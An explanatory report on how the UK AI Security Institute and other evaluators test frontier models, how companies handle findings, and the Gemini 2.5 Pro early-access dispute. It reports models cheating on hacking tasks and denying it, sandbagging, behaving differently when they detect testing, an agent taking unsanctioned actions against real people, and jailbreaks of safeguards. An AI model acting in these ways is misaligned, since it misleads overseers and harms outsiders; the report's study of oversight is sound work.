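The AI Security Institute has at least published what it wants from companies. In *Early lessons*, it asked for a helpful-only version of the model as well as the public one. It also wanted to switch safeguards on and off, to fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), and to see the results of the company's own tests. It wanted assurances that companies would not log its test questions.

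Some of these requests had not been met 14 months later. In an appendix to the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute acknowledged that it often had no access to fine-tuning. Customers can sometimes fine-tune a model themselves, and may bring out abilities that the testers never saw. Ilott and Leung had expected government plans for a law on the institute to give companies long-term clarity about how to work with it, but there is still no such law.

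### Relying on a favorable result

When a company announces that the UK institute tested its model and found no serious danger, how much a reader can learn from that result depends first on how thorough the test was. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute described a pilot scheme with three levels of testing. The lightest uses automated tests and takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. The institute had low confidence that such tests would reveal a model's full abilities. The standard level adds manual work, such as developing new attacks, and testing alone takes one to two weeks. The most intensive level can take several weeks and may include studies of whether the model helps people carry out harmful tasks.

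Under this scheme, the institute would move to a deeper test if a lighter one produced worrying results. That saves time, but a light test can miss a danger, in which case the deeper test would not be run. The institute listed this as an open problem. A favorable result is hard to interpret unless the company or the institute discloses which level of test produced it.

Test results also depend on the computing budget, particularly for hacking. An AI agent works by producing tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and testers usually cap how many it can use. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that standard caps might be preventing tests from showing some of what models could do. It published a broader briefing, *More compute, more capability*, in July.

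For the briefing, researchers gave models increasingly large token budgets and recorded how their scores changed. They measured hacking ability by the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate for the most advanced models rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million, so a tester using only the smaller budget would have underestimated them.

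One of the institute's simulated attacks, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test with a lower cap would have wrongly suggested that the models were all incapable of it.

The institute rightly concludes that if a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is a lower bound on its ability. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with a larger budget. Newer models also gained more from larger budgets than older ones did, so the underestimate tends to be largest for the models that companies are about to release. Real attackers may spend more than the testers did, and the same attack will become cheaper as the price of tokens falls.

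Extra computing power doesn't always help, and on a set of healthcare tasks, scores leveled off within the usual budget. The gains seem to be largest in work such as hacking and programming, where a model can check whether it has succeeded and try again. The institute now tests models at several budgets and is working on ways to tell when a budget is large enough. It warned that low-budget tests could distort decisions about whether to release a model, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

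A model can also make its score misleading by cheating. In July 2026 the institute reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, but overstating skill is not the most dangerous error in a hacking test. The denials are more worrying for anyone who relies on a model's account of its own work.

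Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, could hide a dangerous ability. For the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging unprompted. It cautioned that the monitor might have missed some cases. In a few records, models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently.

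As the institutes warned about Sonnet, even an accurate result may not apply to a later version of the model. A statistical method in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) may partly address this problem. The paper analyzed 192 models' answers to eight sets of safety tests and found that the method could detect simple forms of sandbagging, as well as when a company had changed the model behind an online service. An outside auditor could use the method to check whether a published result was out of date.

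On 28 July 2026, the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. The institute had run the test 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet, for a total of 19 such actions. The institute stopped the activity within about an hour of discovering it and disclosed the incident in August.

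The AI Security Institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had introduced live monitoring and stricter controls on internet access, and could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A model launched during the pause may have missed the institute's hardest hacking tests, so "tested by the UK institute" could have meant less in September than in June. The new controls may also make the tests less realistic, since the institute had given the agents internet access to match what an attacker would have.

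Testing just before release can also come too late. In its October 2026 guidance on best practice, the AI Security Institute wrote that recent progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier models. It was especially concerned about risks that emerge while a company is still developing a model. For instance, an unreleased model that can act on its own might break into other systems from inside the company's network and harm people a few weeks before it passes a pre-release test.

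## Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the pledge of early access

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 and gave it to the UK's AI Security Institute only afterwards, too late for the institute to warn about it before release. Five months later, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises on AI safety. Google then acknowledged when it had shared the model, but maintained that it had kept its promises.

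### The release and the model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and called it "experimental". Within days it had opened the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. It did not publish a model card (its name for a system card) alongside the model.

On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and would publish more safety information. The spokesperson did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute, so confirming that an institute had evaluated this one too would have been good publicity.

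Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It listed tests for dangerous abilities among those the company had run, but gave no results from them. It mentioned no testers from outside Google, only evaluators "outside of the model development team", who apparently still worked for the company.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager". He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety testing or had decided to hold back results until a fuller release. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

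On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included results for dangerous abilities and mentioned unnamed outside testers. On 9 May Google updated the card again to explain that, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it was reporting only its internal tests. These were least thorough on chemistry, where Google used only multiple-choice questions, while experts graded the model's longer answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Google said its outside testers did cover chemistry but left out their findings, so readers could not tell whether the model posed a chemical danger.

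The longer card also warned that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed one of Google's alert thresholds for hacking, which are set well below the level at which Google thinks a model could do severe harm. The model still failed most of the hardest hacking challenges, solving 4 of 12 in a new set of tests. But Google thought that within months a revised version might be able to cut the cost of a major cyber-attack to a tenth or less. Google said it was testing more often and speeding up its protective measures.

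By Google's account, the model was not yet dangerous, and there is no sign that the late access led to any harm. But the judgment was fairly close on hacking, which the UK institute specializes in, and the institute had no chance to check that judgment before hundreds of millions of people could use the model.

### The parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI UK, a campaign group, made the accusation on 29 August 2025 in its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. Its volunteers had emailed members of Parliament asking them to sign. Press reports counted 60 signatories, and the group now lists 63, from more than ten parties. They include 14 members of the House of Commons, 20 peers, two bishops and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights,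 both signed. The letter had no official force, so Google had no duty to answer it.

Its central charge was that Google had broken item VIII of the Seoul commitments, on explaining the part that governments and other outsiders play in assessing risks. The signatories called this a "troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
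- publish a timetable for releasing safety reports on all future models
- state for each model which government agencies and other outsiders are testing it, and exactly when

The letter was somewhat unfair about what Google had published. It criticized Google for publishing only a "minimal" model card, a month after the release, but did not mention the much longer version of 28 April or the technical report that followed in late June. Its complaint about outside testing was better founded, since even the longer card named no testers.

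Other companies had done much the same. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and xAI had still not published one for Grok 4, which it released in July. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

### What Google said it had promised

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), a spokesperson said that Google's models undergo "rigorous safety checks" during development, that the UK institute and other outside testers carry out some of them, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

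Most readers would take this to mean that the UK institute had tested the model before its release. However, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after 25 March, and did not say how long after. It also named three of its other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

In April, Google had explained why the model card was missing. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, said an experimental release was limited and meant to gather feedback and improve the model before its full launch. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the full launch. The company also planned only one detailed technical report for each family of models, after general release.

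The letter's definition of deployment is better for judging risk, because someone who wants help with a cyber-attack can get it from an experimental model as easily as from a finished one. It was also hard to call the release limited once Google had opened the model to all its free users. Google's position still has some merit, since companies revise preview models every few weeks, and a full report on each revision would take a lot of work and soon be out of date.

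Google's defense is stronger on the wording of its promises. The Seoul text does not include a promise of early access for governments or a deadline for reports on individual models. Item VIII could also mean that a company must describe its general practice, not list the testers of each model.

The Bletchley promise of November 2023 is a bigger problem for Google. Matt Clifford, who represented the prime minister at that summit, told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that nine developers had agreed to work with governments on testing models before deployment for "the most extreme risks". Google was one of them. But when the committee considered whether companies had broken this promise, its report *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) called it a "reported agreement". The letter to Hassabis did not rely on the Bletchley promise, perhaps because the Seoul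 promises were easier to quote.

| Promise | What Google did | Did Google keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess a model's risks before deploying it (Seoul) | Said it had tested the model internally before release | Probably, but outsiders have only Google's word |
| Be open about how it carries out its commitments (Seoul) | Published a short card after 22 days and fuller results after 34 | Late by any ordinary standard, but the text sets no deadline for reports on individual models |
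| Explain how governments are involved (Seoul) | Left the question unanswered in April and answered it in August | Not in spirit, though arguably in wording |
| Work with governments on testing before deployment (Bletchley) | Gave the UK institute the model after release | No, if the promise covered every frontier model |

### The 2024 complaints and the proposal to name companies

Doubts about early access went back more than a year, and at first Google had a better record than its competitors. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the UK institute test a model before release, while Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. When asked in the House of Commons that month, the technology secretary did not confirm which models the institute would test.

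The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee could not establish whether the report was accurate. It asked the government to say which models the institute had tested before release, how it had tested them and what it had found. It also asked whether developers had made changes as a result, or had refused requests to do so. It called on the government to list the models the institute could not access, name any developer that had refused access, and give the developer's reasons.

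The Labour government, which had by then replaced the Conservatives, published its response on 10 January 2025, according to Parliament's record of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). It said that the institute was working with several developers, but that it could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive, according to a law firm's summary (Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*). It was still trying to secure agreements on access before and after deployment, according to another firm's summary (Wiggin, *Governance of AI*). Neither summary mentions the government naming any developer for refusing access.

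Ministers kept to this position. In July 2025, when a member of Parliament asked how the government would get companies to honor the Seoul commitments, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to "stand by their agreements" (reproduced by Parallel Parliament). The institute was part of Clark's department and may well have known by then when it had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, asked about xAI's Grok, said the government did not give a "running commentary" on which models it could access, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

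Four months later, Narayan did name some companies. Defending the voluntary system before a Commons committee, he said the institute had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The government can evidently disclose who is cooperating when the answer is favourable. He did not list xAI or Meta, but that does not show that either had refused.

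The committee's proposal would have cost little and needed no new law. The Gemini dispute offers some evidence that publicity can push companies to disclose, since Google answered the question about the UK institute only when a critical letter was about to appear. But the government would have had to be willing to embarrass companies whose help it wanted, and a company that feared embarrassment might promise less.

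The proposal also had a gap. A list of companies that had refused access would have left out Google, which gave access to Gemini 2.5 Pro late. A list showing when the institute received each model and when the company released it would have shown the delay. The letter's request for exact testing dates would fill this gap. Publishing the two dates after a launch seems unlikely to help an attacker or reveal much to a competitor.

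### Telling a kept promise from a broken one

Suppose one company privately agrees to give the UK institute its models two weeks before launch, and another agrees to do so "where practicable". Both then hand over a model a week after launch. The first company has broken its agreement and the second may have kept its own, but both can truthfully announce that the institute tested their model. Without the terms or the dates, outsiders cannot tell the two companies apart. The dates would show that both tests were late, but outsiders would also need the terms to know which company had broken its agreement.

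This difficulty affects other voluntary promises too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they had made to the Biden administration from 2023 on. It divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no items and gave a point only where a company's own published documents showed that it had met the item. The average score was 53%, and 11 companies got zero for protecting their model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Some of those companies presumably do guard their weights but do not publish how. The paper acknowledges that a low score can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence.

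Wang and colleagues also pointed out that companies sometimes aren't authorized to disclose what they have shared with governments. That may explain why some companies stay silent, but it probably doesn't explain Google's silence in April 2025, because Google answered the same question in August.

The institute could settle such disputes by publishing the dates itself, but if it complained publicly about one launch, it could lose early access to the next model.

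The institute's behavior is consistent with that worry. The TIME and Fortune articles about the Gemini dispute quote nobody from the institute. That December, it expanded its work with Google DeepMind. The same month, it acknowledged that its access to fine-tuning was limited but did not name the companies responsible. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were building "cosier relationships" with the testing bodies, according to *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025).

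None of this proves that the institute kept quiet for fear of losing access. Ministers refuse to comment on access in general, which protects cooperative companies as well as uncooperative ones, and institute officials may simply be following that rule. A confidentiality clause could also explain their silence. Or Google may never have agreed to provide Gemini 2.5 Pro early, in which case the institute had nothing to complain about. No current or former official appears to have said publicly that the institute kept quiet to protect its access.

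The institute has also published findings unflattering to companies, which suggests that it doesn't avoid all conflict with them. These include its jailbreaks of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, according to eWEEK, unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during its hacking tests in July 2026. But those findings concern how a model behaves, which a company can often fix and may be glad to learn. Accusing a company of withholding a model would mean criticizing the company's conduct, and the institute seems never to have publicly made such an accusation. Its silence about a launch is therefore poor evidence that it received the model on time.

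Google seems to have returned to early access with its next major model. A parliamentary question in January 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, referred to Google DeepMind giving the institute Gemini 3 before deployment. The letter may have prompted this, the institute may have pressed for it privately, or Google may have planned it all along.

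## Findings reported by the companies, and whether they acted on them

In their 2024 joint reports, the American and British institutes did not say what the companies had done about the findings. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that the institutes had found in its systems and how it had responded. Their accounts are good evidence that private testing leads companies to fix some weaknesses. But the companies chose the examples, and a much larger study published in November 2026 found that few serious findings had received a response that outsiders could verify.

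### The September 2025 disclosures

OpenAI made the fastest fix, to ChatGPT Agent, its product that browses the web and operates a computer for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US institute had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. Its staff found two flaws but first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to attackers. They then found a way around those protections, and the full attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

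The UK institute worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025 it looked for universal jailbreaks in prototypes, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tried again. The two teams met about once a week, and the work continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

Anthropic asked both institutes to test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to spot and block jailbreaks. The institutes tested several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before launch and also found weaknesses after launch. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits "government red-teamers" with these findings, so readers can't tell which institute found what.

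| Weakness | Company | Reported response | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flaws that could let an attacker take over an agent's session | OpenAI | Fixed both | One business day |
| More than a dozen reports on biological safeguards | OpenAI | Some led to product fixes, some to better enforcement, some to retrained filters | Not given |
| Hidden instructions that misled the filters | Anthropic | Patched | Not given |
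| A universal jailbreak that standard detection missed | Anthropic | Redesigned the safeguards | Not given |
| Harmful requests in disguised form | Anthropic | Improved detection | Not given |
| A universal jailbreak that an automated system had refined | Anthropic | Still using it to improve the safeguards | Unfinished |

The ChatGPT Agent case is a strong argument for telling an institute or a company before the public. After OpenAI had fixed the flaws, it was able to disclose what an attacker could have done and how often the attack worked, without explaining how to carry it out. OpenAI dated the work to July 2025, the month it released ChatGPT Agent, which suggests the released product was exposed for a few weeks at most.

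The outcome of the biological work is harder to judge. OpenAI listed three kinds of improvement and wrote that "some" of the reports had led to each, so the improvements could address all of the reports or only half of them. Readers can't tell whether any serious weakness remained unfixed when OpenAI released GPT-5.

OpenAI reported the UK institute's view that the safeguards had been "substantially strengthened". Toward the end of testing, getting past the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. This assessment is useful because the institute tried again after the fixes. It also implies that the institute could still find universal jailbreaks, though with more effort.

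### What the testers could see

The companies were more open about access than the institutes had been in 2024. OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some protections so the institute could test others separately. Anthropic provided models with protections ranging from none to full, along with design documents, a list of known weaknesses and the filters' live scores. Its staff were in contact with the testers daily at critical times.

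This covers much of what the UK institute had asked for in October 2024, but neither company mentioned fine-tuning.

Such deep access makes the findings harder to interpret. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers, unlike the institute, would not see its monitors' reasoning and would have to avoid being banned. A bare count of successful jailbreaks could therefore make the product look more dangerous than it was. Publishing the test conditions with the result would help readers account for this, so it is a weak reason to withhold both.

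The institutes did not publish their own accounts of this work. The AI Security Institute welcomed the companies' posts and, like NIST, directed readers to them. Two governments endorsed the posts, so the companies probably didn't invent the fixes or badly exaggerate them. But the endorsements don't help readers judge what the companies left out.

Publishing the kinds of weakness that testers find also helps other developers. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) warns that researchers who find a flaw often tell only one developer, although other companies' systems may share it. The paper proposes a center that would pass reports to everyone affected. A government institute that tests several companies' models is well placed to do this, but confidentiality terms may prevent it from warning one company about a flaw it found in another's model.

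### How a finding enters a system card

For most models, the public would expect to read about an institute's findings in the system card. The institute sends its results to the company, whose staff decide whether to mention them and how much to include. The confidential agreements may let an institute correct mistakes or object to the wording, but the company still writes the card.

Suppose an institute reports that two experts got past the filters in four hours, and that the company's fix stopped one of the three methods the experts used. The company could publish those details, or it could write only that "external testers identified areas for improvement, and we have strengthened our safeguards". Both versions would be true, but a customer could use only the first to judge the risk.

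At some companies, staff also decide how serious an outside finding is. According to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Google DeepMind's outside testers hand over their analyses, raw data and test materials. Google's own experts then rate the severity of the harm and write the reports. Google pays these testers for their time, so the process may differ for government institutes. In the same survey, xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers.

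The industry tends to treat outside tests as support for a company's own conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes them as a way to "confirm evaluations or claims" where appropriate. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also starts by describing them as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them, though it mentions blind spots and transparency too. A result that contradicts the company is hard to fit into a document organized around the company's claims, even if nobody intends to hide it.

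Most of the evidence in system cards comes from the companies themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organizations behind them and those organizations' funders. Of these evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 from outsiders, or roughly two per card. The same few outside organizations appeared in several developers' cards, and developers funded some of the organizations that helped evaluate their models.

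A high internal share isn't necessarily a bad sign, since a company knows its model best and can test it the longest. The count also treats a two-day check and a two-month study as one evaluation each. Because the study relied on what companies and funders disclose, it would miss an institute's test that a company left out of its card.

### METR's terms for work the public may rely on

METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, shows that a tester can keep a company's secrets and still control its own conclusions. It usually depends on companies for access, as the institutes do, but unlike them it has published the main rules on who can change its reports.

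METR's public list has 15 evaluation reports, 12 marked "partnership" and 3 marked "no company involvement". Those three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families that anyone could download. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, in 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed the companies' unpublished evidence. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but METR gave them no editorial control. For instance, if a company refused to let METR publish how many times its AI agents had misbehaved, METR could still write that it found the company's controls weak.

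A company could still weaken a critical report by withholding the facts that best support it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a possible limit on redactions, similar to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Companies could remove material that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to someone else or dangerous to publish, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable. Someone outside the company would probably need to check the redactions, since a company could call almost any embarrassing number commercially sensitive.

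The same paper describes a much more limited form of disclosure, in which an evaluator reveals only that a review took place, what it was for, and when it happened. This protects secrets, but readers have no way to judge whether the developer fixed anything. Many public mentions of the UK institute's tests omit even the dates.

METR has used its freedom to disagree with a company. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development was very low. METR reviewed that section and wrote that it "would likely disagree" if it had only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged later, including its own tests, and recommended larger and better surveys of Anthropic's staff. Readers of the review learn that the conclusion was probably right but that Anthropic had not properly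 supported it. The institutes' 2024 reports contain no comparable judgment of a company's reasoning.

Confidentiality before launch did not prevent this openness. METR gives unreleased models animal code names and lets only the researchers on a project see the models' output (METR, 2026). The UK institute similarly restricts information among its staff.

Critics have questioned METR's independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that many non-profit evaluators share funders, former colleagues and board members with one another and with the AI industry. He traced much of their money to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded a lot of work on catastrophic AI risk. METR refuses payment from companies, but that does not answer this criticism. However, donors who fear AI catastrophe would be more likely to push an evaluator to exaggerate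 danger than to excuse a company. Personal ties to the industry seem the bigger worry for anyone who wants METR to be tough on developers.

Other evaluators now want similar terms. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. In response, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and be open about their methods, results, access and terms. Apollo Research, an evaluation organization, welcomed the companies' plans in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that they might achieve little if the findings had little influence on decisions.

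### OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations

A test helps reduce risk, according to *Audit Cards* (2025), only if it is technically rigorous and feeds into decisions. OpenAI addressed the first requirement in guidance it published on 29 May 2026. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that an outside report specify:

- what claim the test supports, such as the most a model can do, how well its safeguards hold up or how it compares with other models
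- which version of the model the testers used, with which tools and safeguards
- how much time, money and computing they spent
- how they drew out the model's abilities
- how they checked for problems that could distort the score

METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some of the tests by exploiting shortcuts. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

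Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model answered correctly. But in 52% of these tests, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave when it didn't suspect a test.

OpenAI's guidance would have fixed several gaps in the 2024 joint reports, such as the missing description of o1's safeguards. OpenAI also wants testers to try hard to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Its advice deserves some credit for this, because such testing can only make the company's own products look riskier.

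But the recommended details are subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", and the guidance doesn't cover who has the right to publish a report or whether the company must respond to it. An evaluator could follow every recommendation and still produce a report that only OpenAI reads. For instance, the guidance describes how the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in GPT-5.5 to explain how to test safeguards, but it doesn't discuss what OpenAI did about the jailbreak.

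### The Belfer Center study

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Harvard's Belfer Center, 18 November 2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked across the whole field for evidence that companies had responded to evaluation findings. They collected published reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, and narrowed the findings in stages.

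| Stage | Number | What the researchers included |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 449 | Evaluations of frontier AI published from March 2023 to August 2026 |
| Findings | 1,120 | Each distinct finding about a frontier model |
| Adverse findings | 211 | Test results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard |
| Significant risks | 179 | Findings that met criteria the researchers had set in advance |
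| No adequate public response | 154 | Significant risks for which they found no specific and proportionate response |

The main result is that 154 of the 179 significant findings, or 86.0%, had no adequate public response. The other 25 did.

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and was proportionate to the risk. The company also had to document the action publicly and explicitly connect it to the outside finding.

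Two of the researchers' choices make the result harder to dismiss. They used the developers' own public safety frameworks to decide what counts as a hazard, so a company can't easily object that the hazards were trivial. They also set the criteria for significant risk in advance, which left them less room to pick findings that companies had ignored.

The 211 adverse findings seem to exclude results for anonymous models, however serious, because the model or developer had to be identifiable. For example, the UK institute reported in May 2024 that an anonymous model, "Green", had weak safeguards, but outsiders could not look for a fix without knowing which model it was.

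### Silent fixes

The 86% is not the share of findings that companies ignored. The invented cases below show how the study's definition applies to different reactions to the same serious finding.

| What the company does | Does it count as a response? |
|---|---|
| Adds an effective filter and publicly credits the tester's finding | Yes |
| Adds the same filter and tells only the tester | No |
| Announces the filter but doesn't mention the tester | No |
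| Publishes its reasons for thinking the finding is minor | No, because it has changed nothing |
| Does nothing | No |

Users would be equally safe in the first three cases, but only one would count as a response. If companies silently fixed half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be about 57%, and if they fixed all of them, it would be 100%. The study's figures are consistent with any true rate from 14% to 100%.

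Companies do sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. OpenAI repaired the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a day, but until it described the repair publicly, a researcher using the Belfer definition would have found no response. Companies also have good reason to delay announcing a fix, since the announcement can reveal where the weakness was. A company that hears about the same flaw from three testers and its own staff may also see no reason to credit any one of them.

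Timing could also inflate the figure. The study covers reports up to August 2026 and came out in November, so companies had only a few months to respond to the latest findings. A redesign like the one Anthropic described might take longer.

The 86% figure also combines findings from very different testers. An academic may publish a paper without contacting the company, while the UK institute normally reports to the company first and may work with its engineers for months. Companies may therefore fix the institutes' findings more often than average, so the overall figure is not a reliable measure of how they respond to the institutes.

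The Belfer study does not include findings that an institute never published. Public evidence on those comes mostly from the companies' own accounts, such as the September 2025 posts. Companies choose what to include in these accounts and have little reason to publicize a warning they ignored. The good examples in the posts therefore do not outweigh the Belfer result, though that result does not show that such examples are rare.

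The study does measure well how much the public can verify. After systematically searching hundreds of reports, the Belfer Center researchers concluded that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. An ordinary customer trying to find out whether one jailbreak still works is unlikely to do better than the researchers did.

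### Responses from governments

The study also looked for effects on policy. It found some documented uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

The objection that action may have been taken out of public view is much weaker here, because a binding rule or order normally leaves a public record, except perhaps where national security is involved. Officials may well use a finding in private advice to ministers, which the study would miss. One case in almost three and a half years still suggests that governments very rarely forced anyone to deal with a risk that outside testers had published.

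On this evidence, when a government institute has known about a flaw, its government has seldom done more than advise and persuade. Officials may still have thought the findings were important, since they had few powers to use for most of the period. But this record weakens the claim that telling a government is as good as telling the public, who can at least stop buying a product or press for a new law.

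### How other industries handle findings

The researchers compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They concluded that formal arrangements inspired by those industries could make AI companies' responses more consistent, and that the arrangements should cover access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

In the ChatGPT Agent case, the US institute had access because OpenAI agreed to give it. OpenAI responded and fixed the problem within a day. Its account doesn't mention whether the institute tested the fix or checked months later that an update hadn't undone it. Both may have happened, but no public rule required either of them, or required OpenAI to respond.

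These arrangements need not include a power to stop a product. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot regulate anyone. When it sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary can refuse it, but federal law requires the Secretary to give a formal written reply within 90 days, and the reply becomes public. A similar rule for AI would leave the launch decision with the company while making the "no response" category in the Belfer study much smaller.

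The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a US board to inspect audit firms, contains a compromise between secrecy and publication. The board publishes its inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems and avoids embarrassing those that do. For AI, 12 months would be far too long, since companies now replace models within months, but a deadline of a few weeks could work for many safeguards.

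The comparison with drug and aviation regulation is limited because regulators in those fields can rely on decades of experience and fairly settled standards, while experts still disagree about how to measure many AI risks. Requiring companies to fix every adverse finding could waste effort on bad tests. It would be less risky to require them to respond to each finding, because a company could then explain why it thought the test was wrong.

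*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies' own safety frameworks are not yet adequate. It scored 12 providers on 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in nuclear power, aviation and finance.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) proposes giving the full report, including confidential material, to both the developer and an oversight body. If the evaluation also drew on information from a business that uses the model, the developer and that business would each receive the findings relevant to its own system, without the other's secrets. The public would get a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. The oversight body would enforce any corrective action.

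### What the public would need in order to rely on private findings

A supporter of private testing could argue that the public doesn't need to see the fixes because the institutes see them. This argument has some merit, since the UK institute retested OpenAI's safeguards as they changed and knew far more about them than any reader of the Belfer study could. If the institute was satisfied, its judgment is better evidence than a press release.

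People who give up access to a finding need some reason to think that telling the institute will get the problem fixed, such as a legal duty to respond or a good public record. The Belfer study found that the record is thin even for published findings about named models, and private findings are harder to follow up because outsiders don't know they exist.

An institute could improve this record without revealing how any attack works. For each model, it could publish a line such as "14 serious findings, 11 fixed and retested, 3 open at launch". This would greatly help a hospital or bank choose between two models. It would give attackers very little new information, since the UK institute has already announced that it found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested.

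## The United States in 2026: wider access and no published results

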